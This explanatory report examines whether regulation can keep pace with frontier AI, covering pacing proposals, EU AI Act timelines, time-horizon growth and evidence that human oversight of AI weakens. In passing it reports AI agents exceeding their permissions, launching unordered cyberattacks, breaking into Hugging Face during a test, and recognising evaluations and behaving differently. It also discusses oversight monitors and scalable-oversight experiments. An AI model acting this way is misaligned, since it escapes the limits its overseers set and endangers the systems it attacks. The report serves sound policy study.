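# Can regulation keep pace with advanced AI, or would it only halt it, and should rules wait for countermeasure tools?

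## The question and the three answers to it

In late 2026, a central question in AI governance was whether the rules for building and using artificial intelligence could still keep up with it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had exceeded their permissions at leading developers and launched cyberattacks nobody had ordered. The heads of several of those companies were asking for a slower pace. President Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

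People give three answers. Some think norms can set a limit at the point where human oversight of AI stops working. Others think regulation cannot do this and only stops progress. A third group thinks regulation will work, but only once there are tools to check and counter dangerous systems.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. That level keeps rising, so lawmakers need a steadier measure to write into law. They often use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed duties for developers who train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War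 playbook* adds that Anthropic wants these criteria to be reviewed yearly and eventually replaced with capability-based ones, since it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

*Regulation* means binding rules that a public authority enforces. A *voluntary norm* is a standard that developers adopt for themselves and can drop. The same rule can take either form. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also floated a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic could not shorten a legal wait as it can its own. Some proposed voluntary norms also include exceptions. Forethought's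 *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer commit to a speed limit unless keeping to it would leave the firm behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. That exception is reasonable for any single firm, but if every firm thinks its rivals are less cautious, none will slow down.

*Effective human oversight* requires that people can see what a system does, understand it, and stop or correct it before serious harm. Any one of these three conditions can fail while the others hold. Engineers may have a complete log of an agent's actions and still be unable to say what the agent was doing, or they may work it out only after the damage is done. Some members of Congress want certain developers to preserve a "kill switch", which would help people stop a system but not see or understand what it does. An *oversight trigger* is a measurable condition,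 set in advance, that brings a legal limit into force when oversight is failing or about to fail.

Much of the worry about oversight concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, with little or no human involvement in its strongest form. *Pacing the frontier* means controlling how fast the most capable systems improve. It does not mean stopping them, as Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

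*Countermeasure tools* come in two kinds. *Checking tools*, such as compute accounting, capability tests and audits, show whether a developer follows a rule. *Defensive tools*, such as faster software patching and DNA order screening, reduce the harm a dangerous system can do. An audit can prove that a developer broke a rule and still leave a hospital's computers open to attack. Patching those computers protects them whether or not the attacking model's developer agreed to any rules.

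### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Pacing the frontier, despite the similar name, is one proposed remedy for this problem. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, from 2023, compares regulators to Alice in the Red Queen's race, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. It attributes the problem to American statutes built on industrial-era assumptions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a full day to say hello.

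David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a worse problem for regulators than slow legislation. People can easily steer a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it has become hard to steer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic habits around it. That same process makes a rule hard to impose by the time people know enough to justify it.

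In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued for preferring decisions that people can reverse and correct, so that they can still control a technology once it is in wide use, rather than for getting better at prediction. He also examined what makes mature technologies inflexible, including entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, doubt three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. With AI, the assumption about knowledge looks the weakest. Collingridge assumed that understanding grows with time, but Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". If she is right, regulators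 who wait give up control without gaining much understanding. Amodei sees more gain from the years since 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and researchers can learn a great deal from current ones. Both could be right, since researchers may know more about the kinds of misbehaviour that occur and less about why a particular system did a particular thing.

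### Limits where oversight fails

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His colleague Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain researchers are about alignment, that is, about whether an AI system's aims match the ones its developers intended. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and want a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. The case for a limit runs like this:

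1. Past some level of capability or automation, people can no longer see, understand and stop what AI systems do, and grave harm could follow.
2. Something measurable changes before that level, so lawmakers can write an oversight trigger.
3. Authorities can make every developer who comes near the level obey the limit.
4. Holding developers there costs less than letting them go on.

Therefore a legal limit at the loss of oversight can work, even if the law never catches up with the technology in detail.

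This approach is attractive because lawmakers would need to know what human supervisors can manage, which changes more slowly than AI systems do, rather than predict what future systems will look like.

Evidence for such a level would include oversight failures that get worse as models get stronger, such as supervisors missing what their agents are doing, or models recognising a test and behaving differently in it. Monitoring that held up over several generations of stronger models would be evidence against it. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. If so, no system would reach the level that the limit is meant to prevent.

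Whether anyone can measure the approach to that line is a harder matter, and one candidate shows why. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, for a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

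where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. Lower is better. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

The objections are technical and fairly serious. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its per-token perplexity and makes a direct comparison misleading. Kaplan notes that the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. It leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training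 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think developers could game the score, though they would still welcome such a limit as one part of a larger regime. Even if it were measured better, perplexity would track what a model can do, while an oversight trigger has to track what people can still supervise. An indicator that worsened before oversight failed, at several companies and despite attempts to game it, would be good evidence for the premise.

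The relevant evidence on enforcement is how many developers are near the frontier, which governments have power over them, and whether they keep the promises they have already made. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says developers promised outside evaluators full employee-like access but have let them in without it. That counts against relying on voluntary norms, but it is little evidence of how developers would respond to a statute with penalties.

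Weighing a delay against the harm it might prevent depends on the benefits it would postpone, such as new medicines, and on how bad and how reversible the harm would be. It also depends on the *option value of waiting*, which is what people gain by delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until they know more. Short delays that developers absorb easily would support the premise. It would be weaker if delays held back valuable uses and researchers learned nothing about safety in the meantime.

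### Regulation as a brake

Few people defend the second answer in full, but two well-known figures each hold a large part of it. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition, AP reports. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would rather have the companies define reasonable boundaries. Put together, the argument is:

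1. By the time a rule takes force, developers have moved on to systems that its drafters never saw.
2. Officials do not know enough to aim a rule at the dangerous work.
3. A badly aimed rule stops useful work, including work that would make AI safer.
4. The dangerous work goes on wherever the rule does not reach, among less careful developers or in rival countries.

Therefore regulation does not contain the danger and only holds back progress.

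The argument seems to contradict itself, because a rule too weak to bind anyone cannot stop progress either. The fourth premise, that the rule binds careful developers but not reckless ones, resolves this. The conclusion depends on that premise, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would slow the dangerous work too.

One way to test the lag is to compare the years a law takes to pass with the growth in a measure of capability such as the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If horizons multiply between a bill's first draft and its enforcement, the premise gains support. Rules about outcomes count against it, because they may still apply as the technology changes. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency, said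 in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The premise also concerns what officials know. It would be weaker if government testers found dangers that developers had missed, and stronger if rules kept targeting harmless systems.

Salib (2026) warns in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that efforts aimed at the wrong danger could impede the very breakthroughs that would make AI safe. Showing that this happens would require evidence that research or investment fell after a rule was introduced, compared with a similar place without one. The absence of a product is weaker evidence. Brookings reports that in 2023 Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but not in the European Union or Canada, reportedly because of privacy rules. Being denied a product is a real loss for users, but it falls well short of a halt to AI development. Rules can also distort competition.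 Brookings argues that licences favour dominant firms, and a September 2026 briefing on Mondaq quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's warning that AI companies' requests for regulation and antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging".

The evidence that dangerous work moves elsewhere would be training runs, researchers and chips leaving regulated countries, or unregulated rivals catching up. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to make the West lose its lead. If a Chinese model caught up during one, that would be strong evidence against his view.

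### Tools first

Pachocki comes closest to the third answer. He wants developers to commit to common limits and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer. The premises behind a view of this kind are:

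1. A limit works only if someone outside the company can tell whether the developer keeps it.
2. Some dangerous systems will escape any limit, through theft, secrecy or foreign development, so society also needs defences.
3. The existing checking and defensive tools are too weak for this.
4. People can build adequate ones soon enough to matter.

Therefore regulation will work only once those tools exist.

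The case that rules need checking would be stronger if unverified promises had a record of quietly lapsing, and weaker if officials could already enforce crude limits. According to a passage discussed on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the US government could require companies to pace frontier development today "with essentially no further preparation". This is plausible for a simple order to stop certain training runs, but much less plausible for a rule about how a model may behave, since inspectors would need a way to examine the behaviour.

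How much defences matter depends on where attacks come from. If they mostly come from stolen, secret or foreign models, no limit on known developers will be enough. Defences matter less if only a handful of firms can build dangerous systems and the limit covers all of them.

Evidence that the tools are weak is awkward for this answer, because it can also be evidence that they will not arrive in time. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models improve, and models to become more aware of being evaluated. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, thinks that research alone could easily take decades to bring AI risk management to maturity. On that timescale, a legislature that waits for mature tools has in practice decided not to regulate. Karnofsky prefers if-then commitments, in which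 a company promises a specific safeguard if a specific capability appears, publishes the promise early and keeps revising it. The best evidence that the tools can arrive in time would be checking and defensive methods that improved faster than the AI systems they are meant for.

The four premises do not determine who should wait. Pachocki wants developers to wait, but a legislator could accept every premise and instead shelve a bill until the missing tool exists, which would let developers keep building. A third option is a *technology-forcing rule*, which demands a result that no existing tool can deliver, so that firms have to develop the tool. Pachocki's proposal does not yet require any developer to wait. It leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits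 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Holding more than one answer

One can believe that rules lag behind AI and that some rules stop useful work, and still think a limit is justified at the point where people would lose oversight of AI. A detailed rule about today's chatbots may well be out of date before it takes effect, but that is no reason to expect the same of a rule against unsupervised self-improvement.

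Amodei draws on all three answers. He accepts that regulation lags behind AI, and because passing laws takes time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November essay he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a legal limit on its speed. He also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. Karnofsky worries both that premature regulation could obstruct progress and that slow regulation could mean tolerating high risk. AI Snake Oil is sceptical of drastic intervention, which it says would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But it supports policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and much of that work consists of making tools.

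The answers do conflict in their strong forms. No limit could restrain dangerous development if regulation only stops progress, and a crude limit could do no good now if regulation works only after countermeasure tools arrive. One enforceable limit that restrained dangerous work with the tools of 2026 would refute both answers.

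## Why rules arrive later than the systems they govern

How far the law lags behind AI depends on how long rules take to make and on how much AI changes in the meantime.

### From a harm to the first penalty

Before lawmakers can act, someone has to notice a harm. With a new system, that often happens late, for the reasons Collingridge gave. When something goes wrong inside a company, outsiders usually depend on the company to tell them. People then have to agree on what kind of harm it is. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it could be treated as a faulty product or as unlicensed medical practice, which fall under different laws and authorities.

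Rules are slow to draft largely because of definitions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers developed many of their tools for systems that do one job, such as scoring loan applications, and now apply them to general-purpose models, which can do many. New Mexico's HB 60, for example, calls for developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but not for a chatbot's answer.

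Enacting a law takes time, partly because legislators are supposed to hear from the people it will affect. The statute usually states duties in general terms, such as managing risk adequately. Standards bodies then have to decide by consensus what engineers should test and record, often with experts from the companies that will have to comply. The government also needs an enforcement body with a budget, legal powers and staff, who could often earn more at the companies they supervise. Even then, the first penalty may be years away, since a company can contest the allegations and appeal.

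The European Union's AI Act shows how these steps add up.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin | 52 |
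| August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to enforce those duties | 64 |

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act covered only AI systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, as the legal scholar Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). Negotiators were still arguing over how to regulate the most capable models in the last weeks of the talks.

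More than a third of the delay, 24 of 64 months, came after the Act had entered into force, so a quicker vote would not have shortened that part. The wait is even longer for high-risk uses, because the EU has postponed those duties. The slowness before the vote happened to help, because the text could still be changed when ChatGPT appeared. If the EU had passed the proposal in 18 months, its new AI law would have had no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT came out about a month later.

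### How much changes during a delay

The time horizon gives a rough way to put a number on the other half of the problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

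METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold rise. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, midway through the AI Act negotiations, and GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles vary a lot with the period measured. METR's January figures give about seven months for the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its current tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably.

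If a rule takes time $L$ to arrive and the horizon doubles every $T$, then the horizon grows during the delay by a factor of

$$G = 2^{L/T}.$$

| Delay $L$ | $T$ = 7 months | $T$ = 4 months | $T$ = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| 3 years | 35 | 512 | about 5,000 |

Eighteen months would be quick for a major statute. Even at the slowest of these rates, models at the end of that period could handle tasks six times as long as models could when drafting began. The three-year row assumes that the trend continues, and its last figure is more useful as a warning about extrapolation than as a forecast.

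$G$ measures the length of tasks, not danger, so a model that can do 23 times as much software work in one go isn't 23 times as dangerous. Its danger depends on which tasks it can do, what its users let it access and how good the defences are. That danger could stay flat for a year and then jump when the model gains one particular ability. A high $G$ also soon makes a list of regulated uses out of date, though it hardly affects a duty to report serious incidents.

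### When governments moved fast

Governments can sometimes do parts of this quickly. On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of an AI law, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On 23 July they introduced its core, on the safety of frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AI changes little in seven weeks, with $G$ between 1.2 and 1.5.

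The seven weeks covered only the drafting. In mid-September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, and Obernolte was calling the progress of the whole package "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the start of December, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Six months had passed since the discussion draft. With a doubling time of four months, that is growth by a factor of nearly three, and enactment and all the steps after it were still to come.

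Rules drafted quickly can also miss their target. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So the bill, as introduced, may well not apply to this kind of incident.

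The executive branch acted much faster. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an order, under export-control law, to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

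The Commerce Department could move this fast because it already had a statute, written for other purposes, and an office to apply it. It skipped everything from drafting to hiring, including the stages at which other people would have checked its reasoning. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It looked at a demonstration and concluded that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the letter gave outsiders nothing to check Anthropic's account against.

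The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). The way the episode ended supports their point about stability. In return for the release, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Those terms were negotiated with one company and don't bind its competitors, and a later secretary could drop them or demand others.

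Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is open and based on technical facts. Such a process would have to complete the slow steps once, in advance, so that officials could act quickly and still be accountable for their decisions.

### What European experts wanted and what they expected

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked people close to European AI policy whether they thought governments could keep up. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements about policy, whereas an ordinary Delphi steers a panel towards consensus. Of the 203 experts they invited in April 2024, 29 took part, with 22 in the first round, 19 in the second and 12 in both. Most came from universities, think tanks, NGOs and EU institutions. Two respondents in the first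 round and one in the second came from industry.

The panel rated how likely and how desirable each statement was on five-point scales. Some 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and nobody found this desirable. While 86% considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, only 28% expected it. Severe safety restrictions on ever larger models within a few years were considered desirable by 48% and likely by 9%. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap.

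This survey records the opinions of a small group that chose to reply, so it can't show how far law actually lags. The researchers also departed from usual Delphi practice by letting new people join in the second round and not showing the panel the full results of the first. Still, the panel's pessimism carries some weight because its members mostly favoured regulation, and 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, yet they doubted that governments would keep up. Their support for regulation makes their other views weaker evidence, such as their low concern that EU rules would drive innovation away.

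One respondent thought the premise that rules lag behind technology was old and not universally true, since laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) do not depend on a particular technology. On this view, law exists to set out values that new technologies must conform to, so it does not need to keep up with each new product.

Asked what would keep the AI Act from going out of date, the panel put enforcing and updating the law ahead of how it is worded. Of six factors, respondents rated enforcement resources highest, with 84% calling them important or very important, followed by powers to update the law at 78%. A technology-neutral definition of AI got 61%. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last, although the EU increasingly uses them.

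### Whether general law already covers the gap

If old laws can govern new technologies, the lag in making new laws might not matter. Dickinson (2026) argues this in *Law Proofing the Future*, and thinks protecting the future from the law is more important than preparing the law for the future. He writes that societies greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, a pattern he traces from the printing press through elevators to ChatGPT. Meanwhile tort law (which compensates people for wrongful harm), contract law and criminal law are already in force, and "fraud is still fraud" whether or not someone used a chatbot to commit it.

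He adds that legislators cannot learn enough about a technology that is still changing to write good rules for it, so large companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. Once an agency has made a detailed rule, the procedures for changing it are so burdensome that the rule becomes outdated, a process lawyers call ossification. Judges avoid this by applying broad principles to one set of facts at a time.

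This is a good answer for many harms. A general duty of care already applies on the day a company releases a product, so nobody has to draft a new rule, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful from the start. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They recommend regulating the uses and effects of models rather than their technical features, though they also expect some new rules to be necessary.

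Courts are also slow, though. Someone has to suffer an injury, work out who caused it and pay for a lawsuit, and it can take years of appeals before other companies know what the law requires of them. General law also depends on enforcement. The GDPR was in force long before ChatGPT, and several Delphi respondents complained that the Commission had enforced it weakly.

The argument has most trouble with harms that nobody can compensate afterwards. Suppose a system might cause damage $H$ with probability $p$, and its developer has assets $A$. The most that a court can take is $A$, so the developer's expected payment is

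$$p \times \min(H, A)$$

rather than $p \times H$. If the damage would be $500 billion and the company has $100 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives it only a fifth of the incentive to be careful that it should have. Insurance can raise that ceiling, but not without limit.

How often this matters depends on the size of the harm. The June discussion draft in Congress counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The largest AI companies could cover $1 billion in property damage, so liability could work well financially even for some catastrophes. But it can't bring back the dead, and it would do nothing after a disaster that bankrupted the company or couldn't be traced to it. Courts can sometimes forbid an activity before it does harm, but they generally require proof that the harm is close, and with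 frontier models the company holds most of the evidence.

Dickinson allows for new law but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general". A short statute limited to irreversible harms could meet that description, and it would leave everything else to the courts.

### What it costs to make law faster

Legislators can shorten the lag by delegating the details. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can use delegated acts to change non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. How much this helps depends on how much power the legislature delegates. In the AI Act negotiations, the Commission proposed that it could amend only the uses listed under each high-risk area, while Parliament wanted it to have the power to add whole new areas. The wider power makes the law easier to adapt, but it lets unelected officials decide what the law covers. Emborg, in her Verfassungsblog article,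 answers that Parliament and the Council of member states can object to a delegated act or take the power back. This is a real check if they have the staff and attention to use it.

Tight deadlines for delegated rules create their own problems. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, which leaves little time for outsiders to comment. An agency in a hurry would probably rely on the companies for technical knowledge, which is how Dickinson expects them to gain influence over their own regulation.

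Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested delegating AI oversight to an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises brokers in the United States. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws and is itself overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version would need a statute and an agency behind it to work as FINRA does, and creating those takes the time that delegation was supposed to save.

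Review clauses require legislators to revisit a law by a fixed date. The strictest kind is a sunset clause, which ends the law unless they renew it. In the June draft, the audit and transparency duties and the freeze on state laws about how companies build AI would all lapse after three years unless Congress acted. A sunset clause removes outdated rules, but it also removes good ones if Congress is deadlocked, and companies that dislike a duty need only block its renewal. During those three years, the freeze would also stop states from responding to anything new. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at a December event that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

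Adjustable thresholds are the least disruptive of these remedies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it, and the Commission can change that number by delegated act. The drawback is that companies planning a training run, which may take months and cost a great deal, cannot be sure which duties they will have. Changing the number also doesn't help if compute is the wrong thing to measure. Wang and colleagues warn that lawmakers like compute and model size because they are easy to measure, although both are often poor proxies for harm. A regulator could revise a compute threshold every year and still miss a small model that someone had adapted for a dangerous use.

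All these powers also depend on officials who are willing to use them. One Delphi respondent saw the AI Act's built-in instruments for change as a reason to hope it would last, but added that in the past "updates have been slow".

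## How human oversight of AI loses its effect

Even a law passed in time usually relies on a person to watch the AI system day to day and step in when something goes wrong. That person needs enough hours to review the system's output, enough knowledge to judge it, accurate information about what the system is doing, and time to step in before harm occurs. By late 2026 there was evidence of problems with all four.

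### More output than people can review

Software companies record who checked what, so they are a good place to look for a shortage of reviewers. A developer who wants to change shared code usually submits a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

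The company reached that point in ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise had other causes, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI itself increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

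The share of pull requests that people can review is

$$s = \frac{R\,k}{V},$$

where $R$ is the number of reviewers, $k$ is how many pull requests each of them gets through and $V$ is the total. At this company $V$ grew 3.1-fold and $R$ only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer would have had to get through twice as many to keep the share constant. They didn't manage it, and the company turned to automated reviewers.

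| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after.

The code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss defects that surface later. Much of the old human review may also have been a formality. Handing review to machines may be sensible for ordinary business software. It would be much less sensible if an AI system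 might do harm on purpose, because a count of reversed changes includes only problems that somebody noticed.

Reviewers at this company had too much code of every kind to review, and they were not letting AI code through because a machine had written it. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

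Oversight looks worse in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers closed, without any explicit review, most pull requests that a person had written with an AI tool. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code for AI research from 224 organisations. Someone other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. For people who operate fleets of coding agents, the rate fell below 30%. Agents can't explain all of that gap, since the same group's rate was only about 50% before the group used such tools. Public code is also an imperfect guide to practice inside closed companies, which build the most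 capable models.

### Work the reviewer cannot judge

Adding reviewers would not help if they couldn't tell good work from bad. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithmic decisions. All of them assume that people can do this effectively, and Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't.

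Green thinks policies that require human oversight of algorithms can be worse than useless. A human in the loop makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame when it fails. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency went ahead.

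Experiments on language models give more mixed results. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably supervise a stronger system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without help. So people can sometimes get good answers from a system they know is unreliable.

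*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from two studies in which participants judged answers from a model they knew to be right most of the time. The oversight methods tested gave no overall advantage, although showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so the earlier results may not carry over to stronger systems.

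Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. They treated it as a contest and borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If the overseer has rating $E_o$ and the system has rating $E_s$, the overseer wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_s - E_o)/400}}.$$

When the system is 400 points ahead, this comes to about 9%. But general ability does not translate directly into skill at overseeing. A model may be too weak to do a task at all, or so strong that extra ability no longer helps. The researchers therefore estimated separate ratings for each task, using four games in which AI models played both sides: the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for deliberate flaws in code, and a war game.

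They then tested a chain of overseers to see whether it would do better. In the chain, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code search and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell as the gap widened.

These are games between models, and a real company would combine several methods and could refuse to use a system it did not trust. But debate worked about five times as well as the war game at the same gap in ability, so whether oversight works depends heavily on the task and cannot be judged from a model's capability alone.

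### When reasoning and tests stop being informative

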